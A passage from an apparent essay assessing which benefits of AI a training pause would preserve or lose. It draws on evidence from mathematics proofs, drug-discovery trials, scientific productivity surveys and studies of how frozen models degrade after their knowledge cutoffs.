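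The software results are easier to count as a gain. Anthropic (October 2026), in "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale", reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude sometimes had to repair bugs before it could complete a proof. Such work used to be prohibitively slow. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system.

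The proofs cover less than "secure software" might suggest. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, other kinds of program or any other kind of mistake. Still, a checked proof stays valid as long as the code is unchanged, whatever happens to the model that wrote it, so an advocate of a pause can fairly count such proofs as a benefit that a pause would fully preserve.

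### AI co-scientists

Biology has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so a model's idea is worth little until someone tests it in a laboratory. Some of the best-documented tests are of Google's AI co-scientist, which was built on Gemini 2.0 and announced in February 2025. A researcher states a goal in plain English, and several agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament.

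In one test, researchers asked the system for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia. Experts picked some of its suggestions, and several slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. Gary Peltz at Stanford tested the system's ideas for treating liver scarring on small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. Drugs aimed at two of its three proposed targets reduced the scarring.

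In the most famous test, José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London asked the AI co-scientist how certain genetic parasites spread between species of bacteria. They had spent years working out the answer but had not yet published it. After two days, the system ranked the same answer first. The answer therefore has unusually solid experimental support, but people had already done the experiments. Penadés has also said that the pieces of the answer were in published work, some of it his own team's, and that the system put them together. Doing so would help a biologist who was just starting on the question, but it is weaker evidence that the system can go beyond what the literature implies.

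Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, proposed drugs for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and people tested them on eye cells. Robin then analysed the data and suggested a second set of drugs. Of these, ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already used in Japan, did best.

All these results come from experiments on cells or tissue, and most candidates that look good at that stage fail later. The models behind these results had finished training by spring 2025.

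### If training had stopped in March 2023 or July 2025

The first pause letter appeared in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and asked for a six-month halt to training anything more powerful. Two measures give a rough idea of what AI would be available if that halt had happened and never ended, or if a similar one had begun in July 2025.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its research-level part. The second measure is METR's estimate of the longest software task, in a skilled person's working time, that the best model can complete at least half the time.

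| Measure | March 2023 | July 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | No such test; models could not multiply reliably | About 5% | 97.6% |
| Length of software task | About 5 minutes | About 2 hours | Too long for METR's tests |

The 97.6 per cent is GPT-6 Astra's score on a revised version of Tier 4 (QbitAI, September 2026, "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!"), so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the revision can't account for a rise of more than 90 points. Better use of the old models probably couldn't have closed the gap either, since raising the token limit tenfold improved models' scores by only about 12 points in the AI Security Institute's tests.

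The next table lists benefits that people had seen by December 2026, with guesses about which of them each freeze would have kept. "Lost" means the benefit would not yet exist.

| Benefit | Frozen in March 2023 | Frozen in July 2025 | Who had gained by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster customer support | Kept | Kept | Firms, and less experienced staff |
| Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone | Doubtful | Mostly kept | Pupils |
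| AI Consult in Kenyan clinics | A slower and dearer version | Kept | Clinicians; no clear gain in patients' health |
| Drug candidates from AI co-scientists | Lost | Kept | Researchers |
| Agents that do long software tasks | Lost | Mostly lost | Programmers and their employers |
| Proofs for 123 software libraries | Lost | Probably lost | Users of that software, slightly |
| The mathematics and cryptography of 2026 | Lost | Lost | Mathematicians and cryptographers |

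The March 2023 column is fairly strong evidence that the models available then would not have preserved most of what AI had to offer over the next few years. GPT-4 could tutor and draft, and the customer-support assistant used an even older model. But GPT-4 couldn't reliably carry out tasks of more than a few minutes, and it showed little sign of the coming progress in mathematics.

It is harder to say whether the models available in July 2025 would have sufficed. They could have produced nearly all of the classroom and clinic results, because the tools in those trials ran on models from that time or earlier. But we would lose the results in mathematics and cryptography, and most of the work done by software agents.

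Mathematics would still have advanced after July 2025 without newer models. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" on a public list between January 2024 and August 2025, though some of the solutions were older. Existing models would have helped too. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu of UCLA spent about 12 hours over three days with ChatGPT and proved a simplified version of a 42-year-old conjecture about an optimisation method, then proved the full version a few days later. Many of ChatGPT's proofs were wrong, and Ryu kept the parts that were right. A patient expert could presumably have got a similar result from a slightly older model.

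For the larger results, the evidence suggests that older models would not have sufficed. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen, who works on quantum computing, writes that he made little progress with GPT-5.5 on a problem called quantum parallel repetition, and that a newer OpenAI model solved it a month later. This is a single case, but it is informative because Yuen knew the problem and had already tried an older model on it. Even that older model was much more capable than any from July 2025.

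Work on the Navier–Stokes problem suggests that expert effort can sometimes make up for a weaker model. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium Prize problem asks whether their solutions can break down. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University worked on closely related questions for almost a year, with a lot of help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August 2026, according to Willison. OpenAI started on 1 September with a stronger internal model and announced a solution a week later. The stronger model may not account for all of the time saved, because OpenAI had heard rumours of progress before it began, and Buckmaster has questioned whether it followed a direction it had learned about from his and Alpöge's work (Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026)).

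Both columns probably list too many losses, for two reasons. If models had stopped improving, people would have had more reason to build good tools around existing ones, as Mowshowitz argues. A pause that allowed post-training would also have allowed some of the later improvement in reasoning, since developers add much of that skill after the main training run. Only the first reason applies to an inference-only pause.

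### Discoveries, patients and incomes

Most of what a July 2025 freeze would have prevented by December 2026 is discoveries that matter a great deal to mathematicians but that hardly anyone else would have missed yet. No trial discussed here found that a general model, let alone one trained after July 2025, clearly improved patients' health.

The case that the newer models have raised incomes is strongest in software. A freeze in July 2025 would have left programmers with tools similar to those that slowed participants in METR's first trial. The amount of money at stake is harder to estimate, because few companies report that AI has affected their profits.

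An advocate of a pause could say that the public would have lost little from a freeze in July 2025 over the following 17 months. On the evidence above, that is probably correct for health and wrong for programming. But so short a period somewhat favors the claim, because new drugs take far longer than 17 months to reach patients, and the proofs of 2026 have had even less time to become useful.

People were also bad at predicting what they stood to lose. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Williams reports. In July 2025, anyone listing what a pause would forgo would have left out most of the mathematics in the table. Lists made now may well have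 similar gaps. Mathematics is a special case, though, because a model can finish the work without waiting for a laboratory or a regulator, so a surprise of that size is less likely in medicine.

### Models that the public can't use

Many of the discoveries in this section came from models that their owners had not released. The Riemann proof involved internal Claude models. OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes with a model that was "not available to the public" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). The October manuscripts also came from a model the public could not use, according to Fortnow (2026), *OpenAI Math Collection*. One exception is the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, which Alpöge settled with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 (Fortune (2026)).

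"Existing models" can therefore mean models already trained or only those already released. If a pause beginning in December 2026 stopped training but let companies release what they had already trained, the public would get at least one more step up in capability after the pause began. The gap between internal use and public release can be short. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an internal version of Astra, and by September GPT-6 Astra was out. If the pause also blocked new releases, most people would have only the weaker models, while a few companies kept using the stronger ones privately.

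Access also depends on money. OpenAI put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes, which involved roughly 10,000 agents, in the "millions of dollars", so a university department could not have afforded it even if the model had been released. A department could have afforded most of the October results. During a pause, a mathematician with a modest grant and access to the same model could continue work like the October results, but only the companies could attempt something on the scale of Navier–Stokes unless somebody else paid for the computing.

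## Which benefits would have to wait for more capable systems?

Most of the benefits counted so far have already reached some people. The main argument against a pause concerns future benefits, above all cures for diseases that medicine can barely treat.

### Fifty years of biology in five

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Amodei predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He expects this progress to include preventing Alzheimer's, curing most mental illness, cutting cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work for weeks on anything a person could do through a computer, and can direct laboratory staff and equipment. Millions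 of copies would run at once, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks they would come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come sooner. For example, biologists knew of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used for general gene editing. He doesn't predict a larger increase because some experiments have to follow others, and cells and animals take time to grow.

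If these discoveries account for half of progress and nothing else speeds up, ten times as many would make biology 5.5 times as fast, and 50 years of progress would take about nine. But this calculation counts a discovery as progress as soon as someone makes it. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. Ten more discoveries like it would each take about eleven years to reach patients, unless something shortened that wait.

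Amodei thinks more effective drugs would shorten clinical trials. He blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, because it takes a huge study to detect a small benefit. He is right about the statistics, since a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. He points out that Covid vaccines won approval in nine months, and thinks about a year per drug would be fast enough for his forecast.

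Covid vaccines were unusually easy to test, though. So many people were catching the virus that a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people showed up within months. In Alzheimer's, changes in the brain begin 15 or 20 years before the symptoms. If a drug works only when taken that early, even a perfect one will need a very long trial, or an earlier sign of the disease that regulators will accept in place of symptoms.

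In September 2026, Amodei forecast cures for most major diseases between 2031 and 2036. If testing a drug takes the usual ten years or so, a cure that patients can have by 2036 must be almost ready for testing now. So either his forecast depends on much faster trials, or it is about when AI will find the cures rather than when patients will get them.

Aguirre accepts that some cures would come later without such systems, but he writes in Keep The Future Human that he still wants to give "AI-empowered humans a go at the problem first". Amodei says the most common misconception he meets is the idea of AI as a tool for analysing biologists' data. He imagines a virtual biologist that does the whole job, including choosing the experiments and inventing new methods.

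The models of December 2026, which neither of them was writing about, meet part of Amodei's definition. They can prove theorems that no one had been able to prove and work alone for long stretches, but they still can't do most people's jobs. A pause starting now would preserve much more of his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" than one starting in 2024, though probably not the ability to run a biology laboratory.

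### Two years out of twelve

Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, with two spent on discovery and ten on safety studies, trials and approval. An AI that made discovery instant would save two years, or 17 per cent. Patients would get each drug two years sooner, but they would get more drugs only if companies could also afford more trials.

Suppose instead that AI saves no time but doubles the share of drugs entering trials that win approval, from 8 to 16 per cent. A company would then need to test about six drugs in trials for each success, down from about twelve. The same spending on trials would produce twice as many new medicines every year. Over a few decades, that would be worth much more than saving two years.

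Much of the publicity about AI and drugs is about the first kind of gain. Insilico Medicine's 18 months from target to molecule for rentosertib is an example. For the second kind, the best evidence is how AI-discovered drugs have fared in trials. The table sets figures from BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association, beside a count by Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*

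| Trial phase | Mainly tests | All drugs, 2011–2020 | AI-discovered drugs, to end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and dose | 52% succeed | 21 of 24 |
| 2 | Whether the drug seems to work | 29% | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | Whether it works in many patients | 58% | Too few to count |

About 91 per cent of drugs that get through phase 3 and reach the regulator win approval, so the chance of getting all the way from phase 1 to approval is 0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91, or roughly 8 per cent. Raising only the phase 1 success rate to 21 in 24 would lift that to 13 per cent. Raising the phase 2 rate to 40 per cent as well would lift it to 18 per cent, more than double the original chance.

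The phase 1 result looks real, though it may be overstated, since a company can count a trial as a success whenever it decides to continue. The result also makes sense, because software that predicts whether a molecule will be toxic or break down too quickly in the body should produce drugs that people can tolerate. Such software is narrow AI and could keep improving during most kinds of pause.

Most drugs fail in Phase 2, usually because blocking the chosen protein turns out not to help patients. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, so we can't tell from this figure whether AI picks better targets than people do. Several of these drugs were also aimed at proteins that researchers already knew were good targets.

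### Mice, people and better guesses

Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, gives a reason to doubt that cleverer design will be enough. In 2012 he and his colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling about 80-fold in total. Over the same period, research tools improved greatly. DNA sequencing, for instance, became more than a billion times faster. If speeding up the early steps were enough, drugs should have become cheaper to find.

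Scannell's explanation is that the tests researchers use before human trials are poor guides to what happens in people. He and Jim Bosley modelled the search for a drug as a series of tests, each with results that correlate to some degree with how well a molecule works in patients. They found that raising this correlation by 0.1 could matter as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. A mouse with a bacterial infection is a good guide to a person with the same infection, and researchers found many antibiotics by testing them in mice. Mice don't naturally get Alzheimer's, and many drugs that worked in mice engineered to get something like it later failed in people. An AI trained on data from these mice will get better at finding drugs that work in mice, but not necessarily ones that work in people.

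Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster and cheaper clinical trials, argues that researchers need many more small, early trials, because they learn the most from giving drugs to people and can use the results in the next round of design. She points to Australia, where a company can start an early trial once an ethics committee approves it, without a full review by the national regulator. On this view, AI makes trial reform more urgent because it adds to the number of drug candidates waiting to be tested.

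Some evidence suggests that better information about people raises success rates. Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics linked their target to the disease. That gain is bigger than the doubling in the example, and it came from collecting DNA and medical records, without a general model. Governments could collect more of this data during a pause.

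Amodei's reply is that a sufficiently capable AI would improve the tests themselves, perhaps by designing better cell and animal models, or simulations good enough to replace some of them. The history of CRISPR supports him, since the important facts were in the literature for decades before anyone connected them. Scannell's account doesn't rule this out, because a 0.1 rise in correlation is equally useful whether it comes from an AI's idea or from a trial.

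The disagreement is about how much unused information the existing data contain. There may be a lot for diseases that researchers understand fairly well, such as many infections. For depression or Alzheimer's, I would guess that the data from patients are too thin, and that even a much more capable system would soon need more experiments. Nobody can test this yet because no such system exists.

### More ideas than anyone can test

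Scientists in other fields already report a shortage of testing. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists thought AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. But 44 per cent said that in the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. Forty-one per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about a quarter said theirs had shrunk.

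These are opinions, not measurements. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented. Checking also takes some of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall that 46 per cent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced.

How much this matters depends on the field. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu explains that researchers in a computational field can guess and check entirely on a computer, whereas those in a physical field have to run an experiment to check their answer. He expects clinical tests to remain necessary for some time even if models become very good. Robots could take over some of the laboratory work, but James Zou of Stanford, who builds automated virtual labs, told Hall that so far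 they are mostly limited to some chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

Better AI could still be useful when the backlog of ideas is growing. If a laboratory can test 20 ideas a year and already has 100, a model that supplies another 100 adds almost nothing, but one that can pick the best 20 could add a great deal. The same reasoning applies to the trial success rate, on a larger scale. Codreanu is hopeful that AI can learn to rank hypotheses, but he also found that about half of the scientists said AI had nudged them towards safer projects. That is discouraging because most of the great discoveries Amodei cites began as ideas that looked unpromising.

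In *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academics who use AI, 98 per cent of those who answered a survey expected faster discovery in their field. Their most common reason was that research tasks would take less time, and reading and writing made up over half of their scientific messages to ChatGPT. They seem to be describing something much closer to Aguirre's good tool than to Amodei's virtual biologist.

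Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) tries to quantify both. Anthropic's economists modelled how much research each field would produce on a fixed budget under different assumptions about AI. The multiples below are from Radar Digital's summary, *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026).

| Field | Today's AI, widely adopted | AI does every non-physical step |
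|---|---|---|
| Statistics and computer science | About 2 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Laboratory sciences | 1.41 times (chemistry) | 3 to 4 times |

On these figures, existing models could increase chemistry research by 41 per cent, while more capable systems could eventually increase it by 200 to 300 per cent. Existing models would therefore provide between a seventh and a fifth of the eventual gain in chemistry, but only about a fifteenth in computer science. Fields that can do more of their work on computers would have to wait for more of their gain.

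These are scenarios, as Anthropic acknowledges. The model largely leaves out the cost of equipment and materials, and it does not measure the quality of the extra hypotheses. Laboratory scientists spend about 40 per cent of their research time on physical work. If nobody could add people to do that work, automating everything else would make research at most 2.5 times as fast, so the higher figure presumably assumes that savings elsewhere pay for more laboratory staff. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in large figures in the right-hand column. Even so, an advocate of a pause can't easily use this model to argue that existing systems already provide most of AI's potential benefit to science.

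### Weak links and explosive growth

The economists Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy, treating the tasks that AI can't do as weak links that hold back the rest.

In a simple version of the argument, every task is essential and no task can replace another. Suppose machines take over, at no cost, tasks that used to take up a share *s* of all work, and the workers move to the remaining tasks. Output then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). If AI does half of all work, output doubles. Spread over twenty years, that doubling adds about 3.5 per cent a year, which would be a historic boom but well short of explosive growth. If AI does 90 per cent of the work, output rises tenfold, and at 99 per cent it rises a hundredfold.

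So going from 90 to 99 per cent automation multiplies output by ten, while automating the first half of the work only doubles it. In the real economy, people can switch between some goods and tasks, which softens the effect. The pattern still helps explain why economists and AI researchers so often misunderstand each other. Economists see modest growth because they consider AI that does some tasks, while AI researchers imagine AI that does all of them, in which case the formula puts no upper limit on output.

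*AI 2040: Plan A* is about the second case. Its forecast of 85 per cent growth a year depends on expert-level AI and robots doing nearly everything workers do. Normally an economy can build more machines but can't quickly produce more people to run them, so each extra machine adds less. If AI and robots can do the work, the economy can build its own workforce. In Plan A, the number of AI workers doubles once or twice a year, and the extra output they produce pays for still more workers.

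Forecasters disagree about whether even AI that can do every task would raise economic growth above 30 per cent a year. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* cites a report for Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, that puts the chance at one in three, and researchers at Epoch AI who think it is about as likely as not. The magazine, writing in early 2025, expected AI to add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. It also expected that the need to run experiments would limit progress in biomedicine and robotics, and that people would still have to take legal responsibility for what AI agents did.

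Neither side expects explosive growth from the models of 2026, because those models fail at too many whole jobs and can't do physical work without capable robots. A pause would therefore rule out explosive growth for as long as it lasted. If Jones and Tonetti are right, such growth wasn't coming soon anyway, but if the AI Futures Project is right, missing it would be the largest economic loss a pause could cause.

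### Four groups of benefits

The table sorts AI's main benefits by what they seem to be waiting for. An asterisk marks a placement that informed people dispute.

| Group | Benefits | Why they belong there |
|---|---|---|
| Available now | Tutoring within well-planned lessons; customer support; most everyday programming; many proofs in mathematics | Existing models have done these things, and wider use depends mostly on money and organisation |
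| Reachable with narrow AI | Better weather forecasts; reading mammograms; drug molecules that are safer and easier to make; driverless cars* | There is a clear measure of success and plenty of data to learn from |
| Probably needing more capable general AI | Doing whole office jobs; running research projects alone; explosive growth*; versatile robots*; slowing ageing* | The work is too varied to train for one task at a time, and existing models fail at too much of it |
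| Limited mainly by other things | New antibiotics; AI in most hospitals; new drugs for complex diseases* | Payment, regulation, trials or missing data hold them up, and a better model would change little |

The evidence is best for the second group. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the clearest scientific breakthroughs cluster in fields that already had good data, such as structural biology. The line between the second and third groups is blurred, however. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a general model cutting the time and expertise that researchers need for complex scientific tasks, so a biologist may get the most from a narrow tool when a good general model operates it. Codreanu and colleagues find that scientists use narrow tools and general models for largely different work. This is mostly good news for a pause, since existing general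 models could keep supporting research in this way. Driverless cars are a possible exception, because their remaining mistakes seem to come from situations that take general knowledge to understand.

The placement of new drugs for complex diseases matters most, because they account for so much of the hoped-for benefit. They are in the fourth group because most drugs fail in phase 2, and the best-supported way to reduce those failures is better evidence from people. Amodei would put them in the third. If a few drugs with targets chosen by general models did well in phase 2 over the next few years, that would be a good reason to move new drugs out of the fourth group. The models needed for this test already exist, so a pause wouldn't prevent it.

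Ageing could go in any of the last three groups. Amodei thinks the greatest need is a reliable biomarker, a measurement that shows within months whether a treatment is slowing a person's ageing. Narrow AI could help find candidates. UK Biobank has stored blood from half a million volunteers since 2006–2010, so researchers don't have to wait decades to check whether a marker predicts death. But a drug might improve a marker that predicts death and still do nothing for the person, and only a long trial would show that. Amodei notes that some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. Nobody knows whether anything similar would work in people, so there may be no large benefit to lose. I am less confident in this placement than in any other in the table.

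General-purpose robots are in the third group because a robot working in an unfamiliar kitchen has to cope with things it wasn't trained on. A robot that packs boxes in one warehouse belongs in the second group. Price may be a bigger obstacle than the quality of the AI, since robots still cost too much to compete with people at nearly all the tasks they can do. Cheaper motors and hands would help even if nobody trained a larger model. Cheap robots that could handle cells and animals would also change other rows of the table by easing the shortage of testing that scientists complain about.

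## How quickly would frozen models go out of date?

Existing models already tutor pupils, answer customers' questions and write code, but a pause would preserve those benefits only while the models stay useful. A model's weights stay the same while the world changes, and the five-year worked example ignored this by giving existing models the same potential every year.

### Three kinds of ageing

Frozen models would most obviously go out of date by lacking facts about events after their knowledge cutoff, the last date their training data cover. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports a September 2024 cutoff for GPT-5, so the model was already almost a year behind when OpenAI released it in August 2025. A pause beginning in December 2026 would likewise freeze models whose training data ended some months earlier.

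Drift is a change in the relation between a model's inputs and what it should predict. Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients are likely to need hospital care, so that nurses can see them sooner. In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new kit for measuring an enzyme in the blood. The new kit shifted the readings, so the same number no longer meant quite the same thing. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that monitoring software detected the change a few months later.

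The world around a frozen model also changes. Programs rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that developers keep revising, so code that would have run last year may fail today. Parliaments amend laws, and criminals invent new tricks.

### After the cutoff

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured how well models handle later events, using 31,510 questions that language models wrote from news articles published between 2020 and 2024. One was whether a US House committee would vote unanimously for a bill that could ban TikTok. Over those five years, the average accuracy of eight models fell from 65 to 51 per cent on yes-or-no questions, and from 58 to 52 per cent on questions with four possible answers.

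These figures exaggerate how much ability the models lost. A model may remember events from before its cutoff, but it has to forecast later ones, which is harder for anyone. Dai and colleagues also counted refusals as wrong answers, which pushed two models' scores below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

GPT-3.5's results cover the longest period after a cutoff, because its training data ended in September 2021. Its accuracy on four-choice questions fell from 50 per cent in 2021 to 44 in 2022, but was still 43 per cent in 2024. GPT-4, with a cutoff of April 2023, fell further, from 67 per cent in 2022 to 56 in 2023 and 52 in 2024. Much of the loss seems to come soon after the cutoff, when the answers are no longer in a model's training data. Having the answers in the training data helps with technical work too. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on repairing crashes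 in the core of the Linux operating system. Its repairs were more often nearly identical to the developers' own when the developers had fixed the bug before the model's cutoff.

Frozen models go out of date much faster on some subjects than on others. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, trained small language models on 114 monthly snapshots of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024, adding one month at a time and testing each month's model on later text. The models predicted later documentation for PyTorch, a fast-changing machine-learning library, much less well than documentation from their own time, but they predicted later answers on a mathematics forum just as well as earlier ones. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that models do best on text from years close to those of their training data, and that they do worse on text from after those years than on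 text from before them.

### Code, medicine and law

The best evidence on recent models comes from programming. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries, without letting the models look anything up. GPT-5.5 scored 92 out of 100 on functions that had stayed the same and 86 on functions that developers had added, removed or changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89 and 82. The gap was widest for the newest versions, and the models' training cutoffs did not explain it.

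A likely reason is that people have had less time to write about a new release, so it hardly appears in the training data even when it came out before the cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) finds a similar decline for newer clinical guidelines and suggests the same cause. A model's useful knowledge therefore starts to thin out well before its official cutoff.

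A loss of six or seven points is inconvenient but not disastrous, and much of the world's software is old anyway. Cipollone and colleagues looked at the library versions specified by about 70,000 public projects and found many that were years behind the latest release. Earlier research, cited in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025), found that programmers eventually replaced only 22 per cent of the outdated function calls in their code. A model trained on the old functions would suit these projects well.

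Basic medicine also seems to change slowly enough for an old model to remain useful. GPT-4o's training data reportedly ends in October 2023, yet experts approved of most of the serious alerts it gave in Penda's clinics in mid-2025. Cancer treatment changes faster than routine care in a Nairobi clinic, so a gap that long would probably matter more for cancer care.

Models can also get a question wrong when its accepted answer has changed. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions of this kind. The models often gave the old answer, which *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) attributes to the large amount of older literature in their training data. *Asking For An Old Friend* itself studies questions about statutes, where answers can go out of date more abruptly. When a new tax rule takes effect, advice that was correct the day before is wrong.

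Models sometimes treat information missing from their training data as false. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that check whether the papers in a reference list exist. Four of them, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged genuine papers at a rate 35 to 62 percentage points higher for those from 2024 and 2025 than for older ones. The exact figures are unreliable, because rewording the instructions could change the error rate for recent papers by 10 to 37 points. But a scientist using such a checker three years into a pause could find that it rejects much of the recent literature.

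### Drift in hospitals

Researchers have followed hospital prediction models for much longer than language models. The hospital models are usually small statistical programs that estimate a patient's risk of dying or returning to hospital.

Calibration tends to fail first. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 per cent of the patients given a 20 per cent risk have the outcome. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared a model retrained weekly with one never retrained. The average gap between predicted and actual risk was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 without. The model that was never retrained could still rank children by risk reasonably well. *Validation is not enough* reports that calibration also failed first in several deployed systems, and links this more to changes in how hospitals collect and deliver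 data than to changes in the patients.

Some of this is easy to repair. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined Polish intensive-care records from 2010 to 2020. By the end of the period, a model based on the early years predicted too many deaths, but it still ranked patients by risk about as well as before. Adjusting a single baseline number would correct this by lowering every prediction. But if individual risk factors start to matter more or less, someone has to fit a new model.

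Adjusting a model doesn't always restore its accuracy. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, three models that predicted complications after surgery all deteriorated between 2014 and 2023. Updates kept all three calibrated on average, but restored the accuracy of only one. Retraining can do more than adjustment. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* covered 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, and found that models performed significantly better during the Covid pandemic when monitoring software detected a shift in the data and triggered retraining. Researchers can also build models that deteriorate more slowly. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) describes a model for suicide risk that stayed more stable through the pandemic and a change in diagnostic codes.

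Retraining models this small takes so little computing that no compute cap would affect it. But an inference-only pause that covered every kind of AI would forbid retraining, which would harm patients for no obvious gain in safety.

### How much does retrieval recover?

For general models, the simplest remedy is retrieval, which any kind of pause would permit. When Dai and colleagues gave models the article that contained the answer, accuracy rose to around 90 per cent. This is the most that retrieval could achieve on these questions, because the task had become reading comprehension rather than forecasting. In a more realistic test, the models were given five articles published before the event. This usually helped, but accuracy still declined over the years, and articles that were too old could make the answers worse.

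Retrieval helps less with code. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, asked 11 models to write short programs using 270 recent changes to Python libraries. With only a brief note about the change, the models adopted it about 75 per cent of the time, and 43 per cent of those programs ran. With full documentation, 66 per cent ran. Asking the models to reason first or check their work added about 11 percentage points. Most of these models were small or old, so current ones would presumably do better.

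In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models on 1,709 revisions to clinical recommendations. For each revision, they gave the models the old recommendation and evidence from the guideline that replaced it. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98 per cent of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 92 per cent, but fully incorporated the change in only 78 per cent.

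Some of the shortfall in the last figure is probably due to ordinary errors that an up-to-date model would also make. When the researchers studied a smaller model closely, only 6 per cent of its answers kept outdated advice. Many of its other failures were omissions, such as leaving out which patients the new advice applied to. It also failed to incorporate at least 28 per cent of completely new recommendations, where it had no old version to fall back on. Another AI model graded the answers behind the last figure, although two clinicians found a similar problem in a sample of 300 answers from the smaller model.

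In these tests, models given the right document answered correctly between about two thirds and nine tenths of the time. None of the studies compared a frozen model that could read new documents with an otherwise identical model trained on them, so we can't tell from them exactly how much of the loss retrieval recovers. I would guess it recovers nearly all of the loss for a single fact that is easy to find.

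### Why old assumptions survive

Retrieving a document gives a model new information without changing the weights that determine how it uses that information. Suppose a new law requires landlords to give tenants four months' notice instead of two. A model that has just read the law will probably answer "four months" if someone asks how much notice is required. But if someone asks it to plan the sale of a rented flat, it may still schedule the tenant's move for two months ahead, because almost every such plan in its training data did.

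The model also has to look for the document. Cipollone and colleagues point out that outdated code often still runs, so no error message prompts a search. They found that naming the library version in the instructions did not improve accuracy, whereas describing the needed function added 10 to 20 points. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that failed even though it could search the internet for the right function for a particular library version.

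### Changing the weights

Knowledge editing is the smallest change engineers can make to a model. They adjust a few weights until it gives a new answer to a particular question. This could work for a renamed function, but facts are connected. A model edited to name a new prime minister may still give the previous one's party, policies and cabinet. A year of news would require an enormous number of edits, each of which might damage something else in the model.

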